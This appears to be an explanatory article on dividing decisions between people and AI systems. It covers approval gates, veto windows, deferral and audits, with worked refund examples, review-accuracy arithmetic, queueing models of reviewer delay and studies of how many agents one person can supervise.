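# Human-led and AI-led decision-making: control, delay and the limits of human review

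## What does it mean for a human or an AI to lead a decision?

Human-led and AI-led decision-making are two ways for an organisation to divide the work of a decision between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The decision might be whether to pay an insurance claim, which patient a doctor sees next or whether a program may delete a file. In a human-led structure, the AI advises or prepares and a person decides. In an AI-led structure, the AI decides and acts, while people set its limits, advise it, watch it or check it afterwards. Organisations now face this choice in practice because AI agents can carry out a task in several steps, using tools to run code or send messages, for example. An agent that can work out that a customer deserves a refund can usually also send the money, so the organisation has to decide whether to allow it.

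Researchers disagree about who should lead. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, argue that people should have the final say however capable AI becomes, partly because humans could lose control of a machine they treat as a teammate. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, agrees that AI should stay out of some decisions altogether, but also describes decisions that human participation would make worse, such as those in high-frequency trading and automated defence against cyberattacks. Both positions depend on being able to tell who is leading, which is harder than it sounds.

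### The parts of a decision

A customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. (OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples.) A person or a piece of software has to frame the question, which could be about a faulty product or about keeping a loyal customer. The next steps are to gather information from the order record, the photograph and the customer's past claims, propose options (refund, replacement or refusal), choose one, and send any payment. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result if the shop turns out to have paid a fraudster.

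A single clerk may frame a decision, gather the information, make the choice, send the result and answer for it. Software can also take over the gathering and sending while the clerk still chooses. Or software can choose, while the manager who framed the decision months earlier by writing the refund policy still answers for the result. Jadad divides the work into framing, generating options, challenging, redirecting, deciding and remaining answerable. Challenging is different from choosing, because a clerk who picks among three options drawn up by software, and never asks about a fourth, has chosen without challenging anything. If the software has already filed the claim under "suspected fraud", the clerk is free to choose only in a limited sense.

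Engineers divide the process differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the shop's system might fetch every record but leave the choice entirely to the clerk. The model leaves out the first and last parts of the refund decision, which are framing the question and answering for the result. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. A clerk who no longer looks up orders, for example, has fewer chances to notice something odd about one.

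### Levels of automation

The four-stage model refined an older ten-level scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, and in particular how they supervise a machine that does part of the work itself. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

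Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a break in this scale between levels 5 and 6. Level 5 requires a person's approval, so no decision comes out until they contribute something, whereas level 6 gives them a veto over a process that runs by default and that they can only redirect. In practice, the two levels differ in what happens when nobody acts. If the clerk goes home ill, a level 5 system pays no one, while a level 6 system pays every claim it has accepted.

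The gate corresponds to "human in the loop", where a person must approve the AI's decision before it takes effect. The switch corresponds to "human on the loop", where the AI acts unless a watching person steps in. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate roots in aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person supplies training data. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the phrase to systems in which the AI drives the decision and only sometimes takes human input, and uses "AI in the loop" instead where the person keeps final authority. The narrower sense, which requires a person's approval, has the advantage that one can test for it by removing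 the person and seeing whether decisions still take effect.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a different objection to the scale. As Gao and colleagues report it, a single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human involvement, and Shneiderman would plot the two on separate axes. The refund shop example supports this to some extent. The shop could pay claims automatically under rules that a manager can tighten at any moment. That would combine a good deal of automation with a good deal of control, though the manager would not control the decision on any individual claim.

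### One refund, five arrangements

A capable AI need not be given much autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and treat it as a design decision separate from capability. They describe how an agent would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using the same model and tools, under five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests searches, whereas an observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch while the agent writes the whole report. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these five levels and traces them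 back to Sheridan and Verplank.

The cracked kettle can go through the same exercise, with the AI held fixed and only the arrangement around it changing.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who waits | Who can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, person decides | The clerk | The customer, until the clerk has worked through the claim | The clerk |
| Person approves each proposal (human in the loop) | The AI proposes; the clerk's approval settles it | The customer and the agent, until the clerk responds | The clerk, even by doing nothing |
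| AI acts unless vetoed (human on the loop) | The AI, if the clerk stays silent | The customer, for the length of the veto window | The clerk, but only within the window |
| AI acts and asks when unsure (deferral) | The AI in clear cases, the clerk in doubtful ones | Only customers with doubtful claims | The clerk, but only in the cases that the AI passes on |
| AI acts and people audit (after-the-fact review) | The AI | Nobody | Nobody, once the AI has decided to pay |

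In the advisory arrangement, the AI reads the photograph and the order record and writes a note recommending a refund, which the clerk may ignore. With an approval gate, the AI prepares the payment itself, but the decision stops there until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a simple way to build such a gate. A developer marks a tool as needing approval (in its example, one that cancels a customer's order). The model can still decide that the action is necessary, but the run pauses until a person answers.

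The information a clerk sees at an approval gate matters as much as the gate itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. For example, a clerk who approves "refund the kettle" may never see that the agent has entered $600 as the amount.

Under a veto arrangement, the AI announces the refund and pays it after, say, two hours unless the clerk objects. A gate requires the clerk's approval before payment, however long the delay. If the shop holds its refunds until a clerk signs off the batch on Friday, that is a gate under Baum and Laux's definitions. The clerk has only a switch if the batch goes out on Friday whether or not anyone has looked at it.

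Deferral is a rule by which the AI decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person, much as a robotaxi can ask a remote worker for advice about a confusing street. It has no level of its own on the 1978 scale because it mixes levels. The kettle claim goes through at level 7, while a more unusual one drops back to level 4 or 5. The trigger can be a fixed rule or the AI's own doubt. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises developers to have agents hand over high-risk decisions, such as large refunds. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes such checkpoints, which people set in advance, from requests an agent makes when it is uncertain. A $200 threshold stops every large refund, while an agent that asks when in doubt can also stop an unusual small one but will let through any mistake it is confident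 about. Feng and colleagues' "approver" fits here better than at the approval gate, since that user hears from the agent only about obstacles and consequential actions.

Where people only audit, the shop pays every claim the AI accepts, and someone checks all or a sample of the payments later. An auditor who finds that the AI has been refunding undamaged kettles can tighten the rules for next month, but last month's money is lost unless the shop can recover it. Reviewing decisions later does allow oversight on a larger scale, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will become more common for this reason. People can also set limits beforehand, for example by capping refunds at $100 or requiring an order number. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and think it may still work where agents are too fast or too numerous for anyone to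 react.

### What an organisation weighs

Control here means the power to stop or change a decision before it takes effect. Latency is the time between needing a decision and the decision taking effect, and volume is the number of decisions the arrangement can handle. Quality of review depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a reviewer stops or corrects, and the false-overturn rate is the share of its right decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Both matter, because a clerk who rejects every claim catches every bad payment but also blocks every valid one. Accountability concerns whether an identifiable person can explain the result and bear the consequences, and the law adds its own definitions of oversight.

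These quantities trade off against one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which turns into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. Review of aggregate performance scales well but reveals harm to an individual late. The paper proposes combining the two according to the stakes, so the shop might audit its kettle refunds but require approval for refunds above some limit. Software can pause before every step, so the paper's claim that a person cannot possibly approve each action of an agent on a long task seems too strong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* more carefully describes the problem as one of attention, since an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

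### Formal and real authority

A clerk who approves four hundred refunds a day without reading them has the right to decide each one but actually decides very few. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their examples involve people, such as top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

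In their model a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who may overrule. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost in effort *g*(*E*), and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows picks the best project for herself, worth *B*. A superior who does not know accepts the recommendation, which is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average, where α measures how well the two parties' interests agree. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

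*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term, (1 − *E*)*e*, is the share of cases that the subordinate's judgement settles. If the subordinate is an AI that reaches a usable recommendation on nine refund claims in ten, and the manager can properly examine only one in ten, the manager keeps formal authority over all the claims but the AI has real authority over 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of them. This can happen even when the manager is diligent, because an uninformed superior does better to accept a reasonably well-aligned proposal than to guess. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. Jadad describes the same drift in organisations that use AI, where people keep the titles, committees and sign-offs after the power to decide has moved elsewhere.

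By this standard, an approval gate is formally human-led but may be AI-led in practice, depending on the reviewer's effort, which in turn depends on the AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rework the model so that a company gives the final say either to a human agent or to an AI. The AI finds the company's best option with probability *E*, and the human chooses how hard to search. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, and the human's own best outcome worth 1, the human finds an answer with probability 1 − *E* if the AI has the final say and 1 − β*E* if the human has it, where β measures how well the company's preferred option suits the human. For *E* = 0.8 and β = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The human searches harder when they have the final say, but under either allocation they search less hard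 as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

Whether the company should then leave the final say with the person depends on α, which here means the value to the company of the human's favourite option relative to the company's own favourite. With the same numbers, the company does better with the human in charge if α is above roughly 0.86 and with the AI in charge if it is below that. In some cases in the model, a company gains by using a less reliable AI than it could have, because the human then makes more effort. These results are theoretical. The human in the model slackens because the equations treat effort as a burden, and Athey and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers behave that way.

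## Does human review make an AI's decisions better?

In Athey and colleagues' model, the reviewer puts in less effort as the AI improves. But even a reviewer who gives every case full attention can make the AI's decisions worse, despite the good arguments for review.

A person may know something the AI does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and therefore pus, while having no cough makes cancer more likely. A radiologist can read about the cough in the patient's notes, which an AI that works only from the image does not see.

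People and AI may also make different mistakes. If the clerk at the refund shop tends to miss doctored photographs and the AI tends to miss implausible stories, each can catch what the other misses, even if the clerk is no more accurate overall. A person may also notice that a rule does not fit the case. For example, the AI might apply the shop's 30-day limit and refuse a refund for a kettle that the manufacturer recalled that morning.

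### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose the AI decides a share *a* of claims correctly. The clerk wrongly changes a share *f* of those correct decisions (the false-overturn rate) and puts right a share *c* of the wrong ones (the catch rate). Accuracy after review is the correct decisions that survive plus the errors that the clerk repairs:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, or in other words if

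*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a clerk who catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overturns only 3% of its correct decisions will lower its accuracy. Out of 10,000 claims, the AI gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong. The clerk corrects 150 of the errors but wrongly overturns 285 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.65%. Correct decisions outnumber errors 19 to 1, so review improves accuracy only if the clerk's catch rate is more than 19 times the false-overturn rate, and here it is only 10 times.

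In the table, the required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. The last column gives the highest false-overturn rate at which a clerk with a 30% catch rate breaks even.

| AI accuracy | Ratio *c*/*f* needed if both mistakes cost the same | Ratio needed if a missed error costs five times as much | Break-even *f* when *c* is 30% and costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.8 | 1.6% |
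| 98% | 49 | 9.8 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 19.8 | 0.3% |

If an uncorrected AI error costs *k* times as much as a wrong overturn, the required ratio becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*. Suppose an uncorrected error costs the shop $100 on average and a wrong overturn costs $20. The same clerk then saves 0.05 × 0.30 × $100, or $1.50 per claim, and loses 0.95 × 0.03 × $20, or 57 cents. Review lowers accuracy but saves the shop a net 93 cents per claim, so it is worthwhile if the clerk's time costs less than that. This is probably the best argument for reviewing a very accurate AI, but it depends on uncorrected errors costing much more than wrong overturns.

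Put more simply, when costs are equal, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the clerk's overturns are right. In the example, 150 out of 435 are right, or about 34%. A manager can check this by having someone re-examine only the overturned claims, without knowing how accurate the AI is.

What if the clerk ignores the AI's answer and decides every claim from scratch? Accuracy after review is then simply the clerk's own accuracy, so review helps only if the clerk is better than the AI. A less accurate clerk can still improve the results, but only by being selective and leaving the AI's answer alone unless there is a good reason to think it wrong. Everything then depends on whether people can tell when to step in. (The two rates are not fixed traits of a person, either. Catch rates can fall as volume grows, for instance.)

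### When people had the last word

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that are now several years old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

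On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) on Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, that is a small effect. The combinations beat people working alone by a larger margin, with a *g* of 0.64. So AI advice usually helped the person, but involving a person often gave worse results than the best available alternative. Which comparison matters depends on what the organisation could do instead. The comparison with people alone is more relevant to a hospital that isn't allowed to let software diagnose anyone, while a shop that is free to automate its refunds should compare the combination with the better of the two.

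The average also combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance relative to the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One study in the analysis found both patterns with the same interface and participant pool. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. To raise the score from the AI's 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%), and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones.

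Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the figures, since a person with 55% accuracy has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference to the results, although designers often propose both as ways to make reviewers more discerning.

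The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because nearly all of the variation between the results (97.7%) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of the experiments were also about advice, whereas a person at an approval gate starts from a finished proposal and may be slower to change it. That could lower both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate.

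### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They first released the study in 2023, and the August 2026 version gives the fuller analysis. Every radiologist saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Definitive tests do not exist for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues used the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

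The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure of the probability of ranking a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided reading raised the score to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI lacked, as the case for review assumes.

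Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though they moved their own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI had no average effect because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Its predictions improved accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced accuracy when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but harmed those who had been confident that the patient did not have the disease, and who were right more often than not.

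More information should never hurt someone who uses it properly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists used the AI's advice, and found two. The first was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which is the opposite of automation bias. This mistake alone would have been harmless, because a person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and any decision that changes as a result improves.

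The radiologists made a subtler error that did the damage, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the odds of disease at 2 to 3, or 40%. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would double those odds. But the AI is responding to the same shadow, so its prediction should barely change the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at odds of 4 to 3, or 57%, and may recommend treatment that the evidence does not support.

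A clerk and an AI who study the same photograph are not fully independent judges. This may limit how well they correct each other's mistakes, and the shop learns less from their agreement than it seems to.

### What newer models change

CheXpert dates from 2019, and the experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, so neither study shows how well people would review the models of 2026. More accurate models are harder for a reviewer to improve on, and models that can read clinical notes as well as images may reduce the radiologist's advantage. But counting the same evidence twice is the reviewer's error, and a better AI would not obviously prevent it.

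Several tests from 2026 score people and models separately, so they show who is more accurate but not how a person would do with the AI's answer in view. In some fields the model is now very hard to improve on. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. Its answers cost less than $3 each on average, while a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. For review to improve on 98% accuracy, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects has to be more than 49 times the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns. A physicist who worked out every answer afresh would have to be right more than 98% of the time, and the checking would cost far more than the model's answers did.

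The evidence from research tasks is mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results, using eight open-ended, scored tasks in AI research. It compared the models with the best attempt on each task by a human expert from a group of 24. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

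People did better than AI models at choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with them on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

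If the AI is right 60% of the time, the required ratio is only 1.5, and a researcher who ignored the model and scored 77% would raise accuracy by 17 points. This is about as favourable to human review as a task could be, but the result depends on how the test defines a right answer. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer.

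So the 77% measures how often researchers agree with one another on cases that one of them found clear. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. By the test's own standard, a second researcher who overturned the first on an ordinary pair of proposals would be right about half the time. Nobody has yet shown that the preferred proposals lead to better research. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement at LessWrong, an online forum, also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model wrote very little reasoning and apparently could not search the web.

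The models' mistakes had a pattern. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well it did so. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models based their stated reasons on fit with that question 42% of the time. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 points. A regular error like this is easier for a reviewer to catch than a random one, but it is also easier to remove from the software, which leaves the reviewer with less to do.

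Two other results suggest that people can still contribute to open-ended work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from six models with papers that people in the same fields later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, above all on their chance of success. The published papers had an advantage, since weak ideas often never become papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

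### Which tasks gain from review

In the older experiments, the best predictor of a gain was whether people alone did better than the AI alone. The kind of task also mattered, but much less. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (a *g* of −0.27) and seemed to lead to gains when they created something, such as text or an image (0.19). The second figure could be due to chance, but the difference between the two probably is not. A clerk editing an AI's letter to a customer can keep the good sentences and fix the bad one, but a clerk ruling on a refund has to accept or reject the whole decision.

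It also helps if the reviewer can gather new evidence. A clerk who only looks at the same photograph as the AI repeats its work, probably less accurately. But if the clerk rings the warehouse and learns that the whole batch of kettles arrived cracked, overturning a refusal on that basis will rarely be wrong. New evidence of this kind raises the catch rate and keeps false overturns low, as the condition requires. Clinical history helped the radiologists in a similar way, though only modestly.

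Finally, an AI with high overall accuracy may still do poorly on a group of cases where human review would help. Suppose that 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 claims are unusual and the AI gets only 70% of them right, while it gets about 97.8% of the other 9,000 right. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. The clerk from the first example, with the same 30% catch rate and 3% false-overturn rate, corrects 90 errors among the unusual claims and wrongly overturns 21 correct decisions. Among the ordinary claims, the clerk corrects 60 errors and wrongly overturns 264 correct decisions. Reviewing every claim therefore lowers accuracy to 93.65%, as before, while reviewing only the unusual claims raises it to 95.69%.

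Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for radiology. They calculated who should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time, and found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, although that number would be much larger if radiologists learned to combine the prediction properly with their own reading. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the average gain (0.22) was too uncertain to show whether doing so helps.

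The radiology result also suggests a change to how deferral usually works. The AI usually passes a doubtful case to a person along with its own best guess, but seeing that guess made radiologists less accurate on such cases. The shop might therefore do better to send its clerk the unusual claims without the AI's answer.

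## How many AI decisions can people review, and how long do the rest wait?

Sending the clerk only the unusual claims may improve accuracy, but the customers who filed them still have to wait for the clerk. A two-minute review can delay a refund by an hour. The delay depends mostly on how many other cases need the same clerk and whether the clerk is paying attention when a case arrives.

### Where the time goes

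The latency of an approval gate has five parts. The clerk has to notice that a claim is waiting, finish the claims ahead of it, understand the new one, decide, and act on the decision, for instance by releasing the payment. Understanding and deciding are the review itself, and the other three steps add delay without improving the decision.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, timed several of these parts in a simulation of military drones. Twelve people, most of them cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones that flew planned missions by themselves and needed help mainly when something unexpected happened. On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while its operator worked out and sent a solution, 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator was free but hadn't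 noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, and only three people used each version of the display, so these figures are a rough guide at best. They suggest that a tool which only helps people decide faster can leave most of the delay in place. Software can send an alert when it needs approval, but that helps little if the user is in a meeting or already has a dozen other alerts to answer.

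### One clerk and a queue

Suppose that the clerk notices every claim at once, so that only the queue and the review itself take time. The simplest model of a queue has claims arriving at random and one clerk who takes them in order, with review times that also vary at random around an average. If the clerk can handle *m* claims an hour and *k* arrive, the mean time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

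1/(*m* − *k*),

provided that *k* is smaller than *m*. A clerk who needs two minutes per claim on average can handle 30 an hour. With 15 arrivals an hour, the mean time is 1/15 of an hour, or four minutes, of which two are waiting and two are review.

The formula also gives the probability that a claim misses a deadline of *t* hours, which is *e* raised to the power −(*m* − *k*)*t*. The last column of the table uses a deadline of five minutes.

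| Claims arriving per hour | Reviewer load | Mean time to a decision | Average number of claims waiting or under review | Chance of taking over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 | 29% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 | 61% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 | 78% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 | 92% |

If a clerk is idle for 12 minutes in every hour and a manager fills half of that time with more claims, customers wait twice as long. This happens because the clerk cannot use a quiet quarter of an hour at ten o'clock to process claims that arrive together at eleven. Spare capacity also clears backlogs. If ten extra claims build up, a clerk with 15 arrivals an hour needs about 40 minutes to clear them, while a clerk with 29 arrivals an hour finishes only one more claim an hour than arrives and needs about ten hours.

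The model is crude, and its assumptions affect the delays it gives. It describes a queue that has been running for a long time, so a shop that starts each morning with nothing waiting will have a mean time below 60 minutes at 29 claims an hour. It also assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time at 27 claims an hour would be 11 minutes instead of 20. But real claims often arrive in bursts, when many AI systems hit the same problem together, and this makes the delay longer.

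Small changes help a great deal when a queue is close to its limit. At 27 claims an hour, a better screen that saved the clerk 15 seconds per claim would cut the mean time from 20 minutes to about 8. If two clerks shared one queue of 54 claims an hour instead of each having a queue of 27, the mean would fall from 20 minutes to about 10.5, because neither clerk would sit idle while the other had a backlog.

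An AI agent may have to pass the gate several times in one task. If it needs five approvals, one after another, and each takes 20 minutes, the gate adds 100 minutes to the task, although people spend only ten minutes reviewing. The shop could ask for one approval of the whole plan instead, but the clerk would see less detail.

### How many agents can one person run?

Customers keep sending claims however long the queue is, but an agent that has stopped for approval cannot ask for anything else until it gets an answer. So if one person supervises a fixed group of agents, the queue cannot grow longer than the number of agents, and overload leaves agents idle. The useful question is then how many agents one person can keep working.

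Researchers who study robots call this number fan-out. The formula is

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1.

If an agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its user can look after five others in the meantime, or six in all. If the user also needs two minutes at each switch to remember what the agent was doing, each agent takes four minutes of attention. The user can then run only three agents (10/4 + 1 = 3.5, rounded down), half as many as before.

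In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed fan-out as a measure of how many robots one person can operate at once. It defined unattended time, or "neglect time", as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In the paper's example, a car has almost no unattended time, so a person can drive only one at a time.

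More autonomy does not always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run for longer but need such elaborate instructions that its user gains nothing. An agent that works for an hour after a brief that took half an hour to write has a fan-out of three, which is lower than the ten-minute agent's. A designer can also lengthen unattended time by making the robot slower, but this does not help anyone waiting for the result.

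Attention time is harder to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), split it into choosing which robot to help, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grew, so the formula would overestimate how many robots one person can manage in a large group. They also found that people stepped in earlier than necessary because they expected a problem or did not trust the robot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight.

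Other tasks give quite different numbers. In a simulated search and rescue, *Plan or not* (2014) put fan-out at 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that could not. *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment. Each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control required about 38 seconds, including only five for the pilot to understand the situation. Five seconds may be enough to see that a drone is about to hit a wall, but someone returning to a half-finished change in a large program would probably need longer.

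Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes that no two agents need the person at the same time. If the ten minutes and the two minutes are only averages, and both vary at random, a person running six agents is busy about 81% of the time. Each stop then lasts nearly five minutes instead of two, because several agents are often stopped at once and have to wait for help. The same problem affects an estimate in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help. The paper calculates that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but adds that such averages set no limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they would wait.

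When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits they had measured to attention time, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop came from a version with a human on the loop, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version forecast busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that drones with real problems had to wait longer.

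A cautious manager would therefore plan for less than the formula allows. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. With a 70% limit, the operator in the first example would supervise about four agents instead of six. The refund clerk would receive 21 claims an hour, with a mean time of just under seven minutes.

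### Anthropic's agents and the people they wait for

The best recent evidence on office work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a stake in the findings. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's workforce and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what its agents produce. The study combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, calendars and internal messages with 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean.

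By August 2026, agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) counts agent hours as the running time of interactive sessions, excluding any wait of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week.

At a ratio of six, a 40-hour working week corresponds to 240 agent hours for each employee. Agents can also run at night and at weekends, and spread over the 168 hours of a full week, those hours would average only 1.4 agents running at once rather than six. The total also includes the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for itself and that the employee may never deal with directly.

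Agents in Claude sessions also spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Either overloaded reviewers or late replies could produce this figure, so it does not by itself show a severe shortage of reviewers. If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, a person running twelve of them has no free time, and each agent is stopped for about 79% of the time. A person who runs only one agent and answers it 40 minutes late, after lunch, leaves it stopped for 80% of the time.

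Idle time is not necessarily a waste. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused agent uses little computing power, while an hour of an engineer's time is expensive. If people are the scarce resource, it makes sense to keep a few agents waiting so that a person who finishes one task can start the next immediately. Despite the waiting, engineers submitted about five times as many changes to the company's code as six months earlier. Idle time becomes a problem when something else is waiting for the agent, such as a customer or a failing server.

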